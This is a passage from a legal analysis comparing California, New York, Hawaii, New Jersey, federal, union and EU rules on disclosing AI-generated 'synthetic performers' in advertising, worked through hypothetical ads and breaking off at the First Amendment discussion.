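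Neither legislature can have wanted a label on that ad. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Enacts AI Advertising Disclosure Law Focused on 'Synthetic Performers'* concludes that routine editing of someone who actually performed generally wouldn't create a synthetic performer. A court would probably agree, because a person gave the performance and the software only cleaned it up. The firm is less sure about AI changes that go beyond traditional editing and leave the performer unrecognizable. If the company replaced the model's hand with a younger one that followed her movements, a label would be much safer.

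### Where California is stricter

In a podcast ad, an AI-generated voice recommends a meal kit. California's law covers a "voice" in an "audio" message, and this one is "voicing" the whole ad. The Governor likewise described the law as applying to "any video or audio advertisement". New York's law excludes "audio advertisements". *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) uses audio ads as its example of how the two laws differ.

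Many podcasts also appear as videos. If the same voice plays over a picture of the meal kit, New York's audio exclusion may not apply, but a voice with no visible speaker probably still needs no label under New York's law.

California's label requirement would not apply if the podcast's host licensed a clone of their own voice to read the ad, because regular listeners would recognize the host, making the voice a digital replica. New York would not require a label either. Many listeners would care more about knowing that a host they trust never read the ad than that an anonymous voice was artificial, but California requires a label only for the anonymous voice.

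California is also stricter if an outside agency leads the company to believe that the man with the blender is a real actor. The company would then not have to label the ad in New York, but it might still have to in California.

### Where New York is stricter

An online store's product photo shows an AI-generated woman in a raincoat. New York's law covers a "visual performance", and Crowell & Moring advises retailers to check every product and lifestyle image that New Yorkers can see. It is slightly uncertain whether standing in a raincoat is a "performance", but a human model in the same picture would be performing by modeling the coat.

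In California, the photo probably falls outside the opening words "audio, video, or audiovisual message." The Governor's press release describes the law in a way that fits that reading, though it doesn't bind a court. If the store animates the photo so that the woman turns around, it becomes a video and needs a label in California too.

#### The crowd behind the actor

In the next ad, a real actor drinks a beer in a stadium where every other face is AI-generated. New York requires a disclosure whenever a synthetic performer "is in such advertisement". Reed Smith concludes that the law covers background performers, while Croke Fairchild calls the question unresolved. The text supports Reed Smith's reading because the requirement doesn't depend on how large or important a performer is. The company has a better argument against disclosure if the figures are so blurred that viewers see only patches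 of color.

In California, whether the company must add a label depends on the script. It doesn't have to if the narrator describes the hops while the crowd watches the game. It does if the narrator calls the product "the beer the whole stadium drinks" and the crowd raises its cups, because the crowd is then "illustrating" the commercial message, even from the background. The company could therefore change its duty by rewriting one line of narration, without altering the picture.

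Under the New York law, the advertiser doesn't have to compare the picture with the script, but it has to label many more background figures.

#### The virtual influencer

An invented woman praises a pair of sneakers in a paid video. The character's owners modeled and animated her with conventional graphics software, and a human actress recorded her voice. California's law doesn't apply, because the owners used no generative AI to make her. If they generated her hair with an image model, it would be unclear whether the law applied. If they replaced the actress with a generative speech model, the voice alone would make a label necessary.

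New York's phrase "a software algorithm" probably covers the same figure. The influencer's owners might argue that they never intended to create the impression of a human performance, especially if every post identifies the character as virtual. That argument may fail, because a lifelike figure can give that impression even when the caption says she isn't real. The caption might instead serve as a disclosure if it is easy to see and clearly describes the figure as synthetic.

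It is also unclear who would have to include the New York label. The law puts that duty on a business that "produces or creates" an ad for what it sells. The influencer's owners made the video but don't sell the sneakers, and the sneaker company may only have paid for the post.

### Ads that need no label in either state

A real actress recommends a budgeting app in English. For the Spanish version, an AI system translates her words, generates the speech and redraws her lips to match. Because her lips are redrawn, the ad may not qualify for either law's translation exclusion, but the company probably doesn't need the exclusion in New York because the actress is still recognizable.

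The outcome is less certain in California, where a voice alone can be a synthetic performer. If the system clones the actress's voice, both the face and the voice belong to an identifiable person. If it uses a stock voice that matches nobody, that voice delivers the commercial message and the company has to rely on the exclusion. A court might then decide that the AI did more than translate because it also redrew the lips.

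The company could reply that the lips move only to fit the translation. It might add that accurate lip movements help people who read lips, which matters because California also excludes "other accessibility features". Those arguments should succeed, but cloning the actress's voice with her permission avoids the question.

#### The film trailer

A science fiction film has an AI-generated character, a pilot, and the trailer shows the pilot in scenes from the film. Both laws exempt the trailer because its use of the pilot is "consistent with its use in the expressive work". The argument for the exemption is weaker when an advertisement uses the pilot differently from the film.

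Croke Fairchild points out that the condition concerns how the ad uses the character, so a character who appears in both the ad and the film may not meet it. If the pilot gives a mock interview about how much fun the shoot was, the studio has created a performance that isn't in the film and should probably label the ad.

Loeb & Loeb raises the harder case of branded entertainment. A car company might pay for a ten-minute drama with an AI-generated driver and then advertise the drama. Whether the exemption applies could depend on whether a court considers the drama an expressive work or a car commercial.

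The two exemptions also differ slightly for music. California's list of expressive works ends with "other similar audio or audiovisual works", while New York's has only "other similar audiovisual works", so a video ad for an album by a generated singer fits California's exemption more easily. A New York court might still exempt the ad because the state's list is open-ended, but a careful record label would disclose the synthetic performer.

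#### The celebrity clone

A soft drink company pays a famous singer for permission to use an AI clone of the singer in a commercial. Neither law requires a label, because both cover only performers who are "not recognizable" as an identifiable person. Viewers may believe that the singer came to the studio and tasted the drink, but neither law addresses that belief.

If the company didn't have the singer's permission, that would be a much more serious problem than the missing label. California's amended right of publicity law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026), would let the singer recover the greater of actual damages or $750, plus the company's profits from the use and possibly punitive damages. After certain emergency court orders, the company would normally have two business days to take down the ad.

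New York's synthetic performer law leaves people's existing rights over their likenesses intact. If the singer were dead, the company would need consent from the heirs or executors, according to *New York State of Mind* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

Whether the laws apply is much less certain if the company gives an invented figure the singer's licensed voice. Listeners may recognize the singer, which could take the whole performance outside both laws. But California's definition covers a "figure" as well as a "voice", and this figure's face belongs to no real person. The company should label the figure and make clear that the voice is a licensed copy.

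### One version for both states

A company could make separate versions of each ad for California and New York, but ArentFox Schiff notes that limiting an ad to certain places can be impractical on social media and some other digital channels. Jablon and Malouf recommend a state-specific approach because complying with one law may not satisfy the other. A company does need to consider each law separately when deciding which ads need a label, but it can use the same label everywhere because neither law forbids anything the other requires.

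The simplest national policy for an advertiser is to label every realistic invented person or voice, whatever software made it and wherever it appears in the ad. The raincoat photo would then have a label in California that the law there probably doesn't require, and the podcast spot would have an unnecessary one in New York. An advertiser that doesn't want the extra seconds of audio may be able to buy separate podcast placements by state. For the stadium ad, using footage of a real crowd might be easier than explaining which people are generated.

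The policy also requires the company to ask its agencies how they made each figure and voice. New York's law gives advertisers a reason not to ask, but an advertiser that also sells in California gains much less from not knowing.

A suitable label for most of these ads would be:

> This ad features an AI-generated synthetic performer.

California requires a disclosure that the ad "includes a synthetic performer", in wording "substantially similar" to one of its model sentences. The sample keeps "features a synthetic performer" almost intact, replaces "performance" with "ad" and adds "AI-generated", which helps make the disclosure "easily understandable" to viewers who don't know the legal term. The sample almost certainly satisfies the wording requirement. It has 52 characters without the period, only five more than the first model sentence.

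New York requires the company to disclose "that a synthetic performer is in such advertisement". The sample sentence does this directly and follows Croke Fairchild's suggestion to combine the statutory term with plain language. The company must also disclose this "conspicuously", so compliance still depends on where and how it displays the sentence.

California's shorter model wording, "no human performer is depicted", is less suitable for a national ad. It doesn't literally disclose that a synthetic performer is present, since it would also be true of an ad that showed only a blender. Most viewers who saw it beside a generated man would understand it, but a New York advertiser has no reason to depend on that. The wording would also be false in the stadium ad.

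The sample wording needs small changes for some ads. If it appears under the real actor in the stadium, viewers could think he is AI-generated. "The crowd features AI-generated synthetic performers" would avoid this and should still satisfy both laws. For the virtual influencer, the company should replace "AI-generated" with "computer-generated", since she wasn't made with generative AI.

The sample would be wrong for the singer's clone and the dubbed actress, because neither is a synthetic performer under these laws. A company that wanted to disclose the clone could write "digital replica used with permission".

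In a video, a readable label that appears with the performer, like the one in the skin cream example, should be conspicuous enough for both laws. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that courts and regulators applying New York's law may borrow from the disclosure standards for paid influencer posts. In a product photo, the store should put the disclosure inside the image so that it remains when another website copies the photo. In the podcast spot, the AI voice can speak the disclosure before recommending the meal kit.

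Croke Fairchild advises advertisers to write New York disclosures in the language of the ad. The same practice makes sense in California, because an English label in a Spanish ad could easily fail the requirement that a reasonable consumer understand it. The California statute gives its model sentences only in English, but a faithful Spanish translation should count as substantially similar.

The company should also check ads that are already running. New York's law is in force, and SB 1050 has no exemption for ads made before 2027. An advertiser could argue that the California duty doesn't cover a video it created and published before the duty began. That argument is weaker if the advertiser buys new placements in January, because it is then causing the ad to be published again. Adding the label by the end of December is easier than testing the argument in court.

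## Other state laws and bills

Hawaii enacted a law on AI-generated likenesses in July 2026, but legislators had removed the requirement to label synthetic performers before the final vote. In September, Net Influencer mistakenly reported that the law was nearly identical to New York's. A post by the law firm Kelley Drye, *Hawaii Enacts a "Synthetic Performer" Law*, also calls the two laws "virtually identical" and adds that a company that complies with New York's probably complies with Hawaii's too.

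### Hawaii's missing disclosure rule

Hawaii's House Bill 2137 became Act 247 when Governor Josh Green signed it on July 14, 2026, and took effect the same day. The signed text, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), restricts AI imitations of real people but doesn't contain the term "synthetic performer."

Earlier drafts had a second part that copied much of New York's law. A House committee report from the Hawaii State Legislature (2026) lists SAG-AFTRA's Hawaii local and the University of Hawaii Professional Assembly, a faculty union, among the bill's supporters. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed it.

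A Senate committee then made the second part much narrower, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 3355*. The last Senate draft appears in Civil Beat's *HB 2137* (2026). It required a label only if the advertiser knew that its ad used a synthetic performer "in a materially deceptive manner", which could mean either of two things:

- The ad deceptively presents the performer as a real person, with a name or biographical details, who describes their own experience with the product.
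- The ad deceptively states that the performer has a particular license, degree or affiliation, for example as a physician or an attorney.

Under that draft, the skincare company could have run an unlabeled ad in which its generated woman rubbed in the cream and recommended it. The ad would have needed a label if it introduced her as Dana, a mother of two from Hilo, and she said the cream had cleared her skin in a week. Without her name and biographical details, the same story apparently needed no label, because the draft required one or the other in addition to the personal experience. This distinction is strange, since a testimonial can fool viewers whether or not the speaker gives a name.

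The rest of the draft was similar to New York's law, with the same penalties and the same exclusions for audio ads and translation, but the state attorney general would have enforced it. It applied only to "highly realistic" figures, wording that TechNet had sought unsuccessfully in California. Its effective date of January 1, 2077, was a placeholder.

The Senate's limit resembles the one the Reason Foundation proposed for SB 1050, and it answers a common criticism of these laws. Robert Freund, an advertising lawyer whom Net Influencer quotes on New York's law, said it is "not immediately obvious" that a person who only appears real deceives anyone "in a way that matters". But Hawaii's draft would have required labels mostly on ads that companies shouldn't run at all, because those ads would often mislead people even with a label. Dana doesn't exist, so the cream never cleared her skin, and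 telling viewers that she is synthetic doesn't make her story true.

A conference committee, in which members of both chambers reconcile their versions of a bill, removed the disclosure rule and its penalties. Its report, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 65-26* (2026), gives no reason. Both chambers passed the revised bill on May 6.

Kelley Drye's description matches a draft from before the Senate narrowed the rule, so the firm probably relied on outdated text. The Office of the Governor of Hawaii's signing announcement, *Gov. Green Signs Legislation to Support Kūpuna Care and Strengthen AI Protection* (2026), describes Act 247 only as a law on deepfakes and similar imitations. An ad that runs only in Hawaii therefore doesn't need a label just because it features a synthetic performer, but the state's general ban on deceptive business practices could still apply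 to Dana's story.

### Pending bills in New Jersey

Two New Jersey bills could affect some ads with synthetic performers, though neither is aimed at them. One of them, Assembly Bill A770, dated January 13, 2026, would require disclosures on "intentionally deceptive audio or visual media". According to LegiPlex's *New Jersey Assembly Bill A770* (2026), these include embedded digital watermarks and verbal statements about authenticity. A company that left them out could face penalties under the state's Consumer Fraud Act. The requirement might apply to Dana's testimonial, but hardly to a generated model in a raincoat, because the media must be intentionally deceptive.

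A4730 would add to the same act a requirement that businesses tell consumers when they are dealing with AI. A legal analysis from June, *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026), suggests that, of five pending AI bills, it may be the most consequential for private businesses. The bill would be an uncertain basis for requiring a label on an ad itself, because someone who watches a commercial probably isn't dealing with AI in the way that a shopper who asks a store's chatbot about sizes plainly is.

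### SB 1146 and fake doctors

SB 1146, the California bill on health care ads, dealt with a more dangerous kind of advertising. A company that sells a joint supplement can use AI to generate a man in a white coat, call him a doctor and have him recommend it. It can also alter footage of a real cardiologist so that she appears to recommend it. Viewers who trust either ad may waste their money, and some may put off treatment they need.

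Senator Lena Gonzalez's bill would have required a disclosure in both cases. It covered ads that presented an AI-generated or substantially AI-altered figure as a health care provider, and its official title includes both "digital replicas and synthetic performers". The May version also covered images, so a photo of Dr. Harris on the supplement's website would have needed a label, which SB 1050 probably doesn't require.

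Only public prosecutors could have enforced SB 1146. A customer who bought an advertised product would have needed another basis for a lawsuit, such as the False Advertising Law's general ban on misleading claims. TechNet and the Motion Picture Association had asked for a similar limit in SB 1050, but lawmakers refused.

SB 1146 failed despite its narrower enforcement. LegiScan lists seven roll calls on the bill, with one no vote in total, and the Senate passed it 36–0 on May 18. The Assembly Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file on August 5 and held it there on August 13, with no reason in the bill's listed history. The legislative session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

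That leaves SB 1050, which covers Dr. Harris in a video or radio ad. It doesn't cover the cardiologist, because she is an identifiable person. In his case, SB 1050 is in one way easier to enforce than SB 1146 would have been. A prosecutor has to show only that he is a realistic invented person with a prominent part in the ad, not that the white coat presents him as a health care provider.

Viewers who read "This performance features a synthetic performer" would know that Dr. Harris isn't real, but they could still assume that his advice came from actual doctors. The company could therefore violate section 17500 even with a perfect label.

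The cardiologist's case depends on whether she gave permission. If the company used her likeness without it, she can sue under the right of publicity, and prosecutors can treat the fabricated endorsement as false advertising. A duty to label would have added little, because a company willing to use a doctor's likeness without permission is unlikely to label the ad.

If she instead licensed her face and let the company write whatever it liked, her right of publicity would not protect viewers, and whether the ad is misleading may depend on whether she holds the opinion she appears to express. SB 1146 could have made the most difference in this case, because viewers would have learned that she never gave the performance.

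### Political ads, chatbots and replicas

Huamani reported that states have proposed or passed many other AI laws, including bans on deepfakes in particular situations. Many of these laws concern realistic AI-generated people, but they apply for different reasons than SB 1050 does.

Rules on political ads apply to ads connected to an election. One of the five pending New Jersey bills concerns AI in election communications. According to *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations*, the bill's definition of a candidate extends to county, municipal and school district elections, and the bill would take effect thirty days after enactment. The analysis describes the bill's aim as election integrity rather than preventing consumer fraud.

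SB 1050 doesn't cover political ads, so it hardly overlaps with state laws on election deepfakes. Those laws may not survive in court. A federal court struck down Hawaii's, Act 191, in January 2026, according to Recording Law's *Hawaii AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026).

Chatbot rules depend on a conversation. Green signed one on the same day as the replica law: Act 248, another Hawaii State Legislature measure called *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It covers an "AI companion", a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with the user. To count, the system must do all of the following:

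- Remember earlier sessions and the user's preferences in order to personalize the conversation.
- Ask emotional questions that the user didn't prompt.
- Keep up a dialogue about the user's personal life.

An operator must clearly disclose that its companion is AI if a reasonable person would think it was human. If the operator knows, or is reasonably certain, that the user is a minor, it must disclose this either in a permanent on-screen notice or at the start of each session and then at least once an hour. A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive practice, but the act doesn't let users sue over it.

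Act 248 and SB 1050 both address the risk of people mistaking software for a human being. But the woman in the skin cream video doesn't remember the viewer or ask about their day, so Act 248 doesn't apply to her. It could apply if the company put her in an app where she remembered customers' skin problems, asked how they were feeling and chatted about their lives. The label on the video wouldn't satisfy Act 248, because the notice has to reach people who are using the app.

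Replica laws cover imitations of real people. Act 247, a recent example, forbids anyone to knowingly publish a realistic AI imitation of an identifiable individual in connection with an ad without that person's "express, written permission". Outside advertising, the ban applies if the imitation causes harm or is used in a crime such as fraud or harassment. The person can seek a court order, attorney's fees, and either actual damages or up to $25,000 per ad, with punitive damages if they prove malice. Their estate can sue for up to ten years after their death.

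Hawaii Public Radio's *Green approves bills that crack down on artificial intelligence* (2026) differs slightly from the text of Act 247 on two details. It reports that the law covers false portrayals in photos or videos and allows up to $25,000 for each piece of content. The statute sets that amount "per advertisement" and defines an imitation as one that portrays the person in "a sound recording or audiovisual work", which seems to leave out still photographs.

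Act 247 can't substitute for SB 1050 because it depends on consent, which an invented person can't give or refuse. It also doesn't require advertisers to disclose a replica made with consent. The Senate draft required a disclosure only on realistic imitations published without consent, and the conference committee removed that requirement too.

### The patchwork complaint

Businesses that oppose state AI laws often complain of a patchwork, in which every state writes its own rule and a national company has to follow them all. Technology trade groups made a version of this argument about Hawaii's bill in March, warning that a state's digital rules can have effects nationwide. Their testimony is in the same file as the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026).

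Hawaii's rule is gone and SB 1146 failed, so an advertiser deciding whether to label an invented performer mainly has to reconcile New York's law with California's. One carefully written label resolves most of the differences between the two laws, but it doesn't help with the rules on replicas and chatbots.

| Difference | Does one careful label resolve it? |
|---|---|
| California covers audio ads, and New York almost certainly covers still images | Yes, if the company labels both |
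| New York reaches older computer graphics and more background figures | Yes, if the company labels those too |
| California has model wording, and New York has none | Yes, if the label stays close to California's wording |
| New York requires actual knowledge, and California may require only negligence | Only if the company finds out how its agencies made each performer |
| California allows some private lawsuits | Mostly, because a proper label removes the violation |
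| States set different terms for using a real person's replica | No, because the company needs consent |
| Hawaii requires AI companions to identify themselves | No, because the notice belongs in the conversation |

The first five rows are differences rather than contradictions, and Hawaii's last Senate draft wouldn't have created a contradiction either. It covered fewer ads than New York's law and prescribed no wording, so an advertiser who already labeled ads for New York wouldn't have needed to add anything.

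The trade groups have a stronger argument about nationwide effects. A company that can't easily keep an online ad out of New York will probably label it for viewers in Ohio as well, even though Ohio's legislature had no say in New York's rule. In effect, New York's legislature has set the national rule for product photos, and California's has set it for podcasts. Whether that is a serious problem depends on how much advertisers lose by giving an accurate disclosure to people whose states don't require it.

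Keeping track of the law is also a burden. Even Kelley Drye, a law firm writing for advertisers, described a Hawaii rule that the legislature had deleted. A furniture store with no lawyer on staff can't be expected to compare a conference report with the signed act. This mistake would lead only to an unnecessary label, but a similar one about a law that did pass could lead to penalties.

The problem would become much worse if states began to require exact wording. Hawaii's Senate draft included a sample label for imitations of real people: "This is an AI-generated depiction and not an authentic recording of [person]." That takes about five seconds to say. If five states each required a different sentence of that length, the labels would fill most of a 30-second radio ad. California avoided this by accepting wording "substantially similar" to its model wording, and other states could do so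 by accepting any label that complies with California's or New York's law.

The complaint about a patchwork of laws is strongest today for AI replicas of real people. Manatt's *New York Synthetic Performer Law* suggests that some advertisers may avoid synthetic performers by making AI "twins" of real models instead. A recognizable twin needs no label under New York's or California's law, but the advertiser must then deal with what Manatt calls a "growing and evolving patchwork" of publicity and labor laws. SAG-AFTRA's commercials contract also sets requirements for consent, notice and compensation.

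If the skincare company wants a digital twin of an actress who died 15 years ago, her estate could no longer sue under Hawaii's Act 247. The company might still need her heirs' consent in New York, and an on-screen notice wouldn't replace that consent. With a living model, a single contract would satisfy Hawaii's consent rule and the main conditions of California's AB 2602 if the company gets her written permission for each intended use, describes those uses specifically and makes sure a lawyer or union represents her.

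## Other rules that can apply to the same ad

Suppose the skincare company uses a popular AI video model to generate Dana, the invented mother of two, who says, "This cream cleared my skin in a week." The company adds a readable label, "This ad features an AI-generated synthetic performer", and runs the ad across the United States and in Europe. The label should satisfy both SB 1050 and New York's section 396-b, but other rules still apply to the ad. The most serious one prohibits Dana's testimonial even with the label.

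| Rule | Who has to act | What it requires for Dana's ad |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testimonial rule | The skincare company and its agency | Don't invent a customer's experience |
| California AI Transparency Act | The video model's developer and, from 2027, large platforms | Mark the video and give users information about its origin |
| SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract | Advertisers and agencies that signed it | Don't use Dana to save money, and pay or negotiate |
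| EU AI Act, Article 50 | The model's developer and the skincare company | Mark the video and possibly label it |

### The federal rule on testimonials

In November 2022, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, began work on a rule about fake reviews and testimonials. Its first notice discussed endorsements "by people who do not exist", according to the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). The rule took effect on October 21, 2024.

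The rule's text, attached to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), forbids a business to write, create or sell a testimonial that materially misrepresents any of the following, even by implication:

- That the person giving the testimonial exists.
- That the person used the product.
- What the person experienced with it.

Dana's ad misrepresents all three. The label corrects only the first, because a viewer who learns that Dana is synthetic could still think she is telling a real customer's story. Croke Fairchild writes that "the endorsement itself is the violation".

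That is right for almost any ad a company would want to run, with a narrow exception. A message counts as a consumer testimonial only if people are likely to believe it reflects the views or experiences of someone who has used the product. Few people would believe that if the ad showed "Fictional story, not a real customer's result" in large text beside Dana. The ad would then be much less persuasive, and the company would still need evidence that the cream can clear skin in a week.

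FTC staff say in answers to common questions that the rule contains "no blanket prohibition" on AI avatars and that the agency drafted it to avoid prohibiting virtual influencers. An avatar's testimonial violates the rule only if the underlying testimonial is fake or false. The staff treat human actors similarly, and an obviously fictional commercial in which actors praise a product contains no testimonial.

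The company could therefore find a real customer whose skin cleared in a week and have a generated woman deliver her words. That would not break the testimonial rule, but it could violate the FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices. For example, if the real customer is 24 and the generated woman looks 60, viewers might conclude that the cream works on much older skin. The company would also need the SB 1050 label, even though the story is true, because the performer is synthetic.

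The general ban on deception also covers ads without a testimonial. If an AI-generated woman silently rubs in a wrinkle cream and her wrinkles fade, the ad makes a visual claim about what the cream does, and that claim can be deceptive. *AI Disclosure in 2026* (Watson, 2026) notes that the United States has no separate federal statute requiring AI disclosure, so the FTC applies its existing law on deception and endorsements.

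#### Who is liable and for how much

If the company's own staff invent Dana's story, the company has created a false testimonial. If an agency invents it, the agency can be liable for creating it, and the company can be liable for running it if the company knew or should have known the story was false. The FTC's staff advise businesses to look for red flags, and it is surely a red flag if an agency delivers a perfect customer story but can't say who the customer is.

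A court can impose civil penalties for knowing violations of the rule, up to $53,088 each according to the December 2025 letter. That is more than ten times the $5,000 that California's two advertising laws appear to allow for each violation of SB 1050. The letter is a template for companies that FTC staff suspect of violations, and the companies have five business days to describe what they will do. Its sample allegations concern five-star reviews from employees' friends and relatives and from people who never used the product. None of them involve generated performers.

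The rule itself gives consumers no right to sue. In California, a customer who lost money may still be able to sue over a violation under the Unfair Competition Law. She could also argue directly that Dana's story was false advertising.

The FTC rule may also help courts interpret SB 1050. Both define a clear and conspicuous disclosure using the phrases "difficult to miss" and "easily understandable," but the FTC's definition adds details. Under the FTC rule, a disclosure in an ad with sound and pictures must appear in at least the same form as the claim that makes it necessary, so a spoken claim needs a spoken disclosure. Online, a disclosure fails if viewers have to click or hover to see it.

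Those details directly cover only testimonials by company insiders, and a California court wouldn't have to follow them. But if a synthetic performer speaks, the advertiser could reduce its risk by having her say the disclosure as well as showing it on screen. The FTC's staff also warn that a platform's built-in disclosure tool may produce text that is too small, too faint or too brief.

### Hidden and visible labels under California's AI Transparency Act

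Dana's video should also contain the hidden, machine-readable label that the California AI Transparency Act requires. The Legislature passed the act as SB 942 in 2024 and expanded it with AB 853 in 2025. It covers generative AI systems that are publicly available in the state and have more than a million monthly users. According to the Assembly privacy committee, their developers have had to add the hidden label since August 2, 2026. To the extent feasible, it must contain:

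- The developer's name.
- The name and version number of the AI system.
- The time and date when the system created or altered the content.
- A unique identifier.

The label can contain this information or link to a permanent website that does. It must be as hard to remove as technically feasible. The developer must also provide a free tool that detects content made by its own system.

Starting on January 1, 2027, the same day SB 1050 takes effect, large online platforms will have duties concerning data about a file's origin. The Senate Judiciary Committee lists three: detecting the data, telling users that it is available, and letting users inspect it. The committee's summary says a platform must do "one of" these, which would allow a platform to detect the data without telling anyone. That wording is probably a mistake, since the Assembly privacy committee says platforms will have to disclose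 the data prominently.

The dates come from the committees' April and June analyses. SB 1000, which amended the act in the same session, could have changed them, so a developer or platform should check the current text.

Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue. The skincare company doesn't owe these penalties when it only uses someone else's video model, because the duties fall on the developer and the platform.

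The act can't replace SB 1050's disclosure, even if everyone complies with the act. Viewers can't see the hidden label, and the advertiser can decline the visible one that the developer must offer. A platform might show a notice beside the video that AI generated or substantially altered the content, but viewers couldn't tell from it whether the performer was AI-generated. The same notice would be accurate for an ad with a real actress in front of a generated beach.

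Some videos will have no hidden label, because the act doesn't cover a small developer's system or a model that the skincare company builds only for its own use. SB 1050 applies to Dana whichever system made her.

The hidden labels could be more useful to investigators and advertisers than to viewers. A prosecutor who suspects that Dana is generated could run the video through a detection tool, and a positive result would be much better evidence than a strange-looking hand. The company could check a video from its agency the same way before publishing it. But each developer's tool has to detect only the output of that developer's own system, so a negative result from one tool doesn't show that the performer is real.

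AB 853 will help prove that footage is genuine. Cameras and other recording devices first produced for sale in California on or after January 1, 2028 will have to embed hidden data by default in what they record. If the company filmed a real customer with one of these devices, it would have some evidence that a camera recorded her, though not that her story was true.

### SAG-AFTRA's contracts

SAG-AFTRA's Commercials Contract binds only the advertisers and agencies that have signed it or authorized an industry committee to negotiate for them. It runs from April 1, 2025 to March 31, 2028 (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). Its terms on synthetic performers concern jobs and money and don't require a notice to viewers.

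The contract forbids companies from using a synthetic performer "primarily or materially for reasons of economy" in hiring performers. If the skincare company chose Dana because she was cheaper than an actress, it would have to pay the union's health and retirement plans what a human would have earned in the role. This is a fairly weak deterrent, because a company that gets caught pays about what an actress would have cost. The union would also have to show that cost was a material reason, and a company can usually say it wanted more creative control.

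The contract also requires a payment when a synthetic performer appears alongside people. If a human actress plays Dana's friend on camera, for example, the company must pay one and a half session fees for Dana within 30 days of the ad's first airing. A session fee is the minimum pay for making a commercial. The company must also contribute to the benefit plans.

It is unclear whether the company also owes the use fees that Dana would have earned each time the ad ran or for each period of use. SAG-AFTRA's text of the contract requires "contributions" based on the session fees "and, where applicable", on "scale use and holding fees". This could mean that the company pays only a percentage of the use fees or pays them in full. *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age* (Marcus, Isselin and Faro, 2025), a summary by the advertisers' negotiators, repeats this wording.

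The difference can be large. Suppose a session fee is $1,000 and the contract's rate for a year on streaming platforms is $10,000. The contribution rate is 19.95% for companies that authorized the industry committee. Leaving out holding fees, the company would owe about $3,800 if it pays only contributions on the use fee, and about $11,800 if it pays the use fee itself and contributions on the session fees.

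If Dana appears alone, the contract sets no fixed contribution, and the company and the union must negotiate in good faith over the amount, "if any". An ad without human performers could therefore cost less in union payments than one that also employs an actress, even though the contract is meant to protect human work. The rule against using Dana to save money presumably still applies and gives the union something to bargain with.

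The contract also gives some protection to actors whose images are used to make a synthetic performer. If the company puts an actress's name, photograph or recording into the prompt that creates Dana, it needs her consent and must pay her at least a session fee, but it owes her nothing more under the synthetic performer terms. SB 1050 gives her neither right. Companies also need the union's consent to train generative AI on performances made under the contract.

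The company could avoid most of these problems by filming a real customer. The contract has a waiver for people who aren't professional performers and who describe their own experiences with a product, although they can't deliver slogans. The customer's story would have to be true, but the company wouldn't have to label or pay for a synthetic performer.

#### The film and television agreement

Separate terms would apply if a studio put Dana in a series. SAG-AFTRA members approved a new film and television agreement on June 4, 2026, according to SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026). The agreement runs from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030.

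Under this agreement, producers state that they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) explains that the comparison with human performers includes their digital replicas. A studio can't justify using Dana just because the script has her age fifty years in one scene, if a replica of a real actress could do the same.

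The agreement says that producers "do not intend" to use synthetic performers that don't meet this test, wording that TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* also reports. The Assembly privacy committee overstated this when it described the agreement as barring those performers. The statement still has some force, because the union can take a violation to arbitration.

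The studio already had to notify the union and bargain before using Dana, and the agreement also sets a strict schedule for doing so. If the studio breaks these commitments, the union can seek damages that may exceed what a human would have earned. That makes the film and television agreement a stronger deterrent than the Commercials Contract, although an arbitrator would have wide room to interpret "significant additional value".

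### Ads that also run in Europe

According to Watson, Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark synthetic output in machine-readable form, and requires companies that use those systems, including brands and agencies, to disclose deepfakes. American companies that advertise in the EU must also comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

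The EU amended the act in July 2026, mainly to delay its rules for high-risk AI systems. Those delays don't affect the skincare company's duty to disclose deepfakes, which has applied since August 2. Croke Fairchild, writing at the end of August, also gives that date for Article 50. However, the European Commission had proposed giving systems already on the market before August extra time to add machine-readable marks, so some older video tools may not add them.

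It is also unclear whether Dana is a deepfake. The act defines a deepfake as realistic AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. Dana doesn't resemble an existing person, but the jar in her hand is an existing object, and the video falsely appears to show a woman using it. A regulator could reasonably treat the whole video as a deepfake, so the company should keep its label in the European version and translate it for each audience.

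An AI clone of a famous singer is a much clearer example of a deepfake. A realistic commercial using one would need a disclosure in Europe even if the singer consented, but SB 1050 requires no label on that ad. An advertiser that used its California checklist in Europe could therefore label the ad with Dana but miss the label required on the singer's ad.

A voluntary EU code of practice covers how to label and mark AI-generated content. The drafts Watson describes, from December 2025 and March 2026, favor a prominent, visible notice over information stored only in the file's data. The company's on-screen sentence fits that approach, but the video model's hidden label would not be enough on its own.

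## Free speech and federal preemption

An advertiser challenging SB 1050 in court would have two main arguments. One is that the label violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. The other is that federal law preempts, or displaces, the state law. No lawsuit over SB 1050 or New York's section 396-b appears to have become public by early December 2026, less than a month before SB 1050's disclosure duty begins.

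An advertiser that plans to run an unlabeled ad and has good reason to fear enforcement can usually ask a federal court to block the law without first violating it.

### The two tests for commercial speech

The First Amendment protects advertising, but less than it protects political argument or art. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a New York ban on ads in which electric utilities encouraged people to use more electricity. It set out four questions for judging a limit on commercial speech:

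1. Does the speech concern a lawful activity, and is it free of deception? If not, the state may ban it.
2. Does the state have a substantial interest in the limit?
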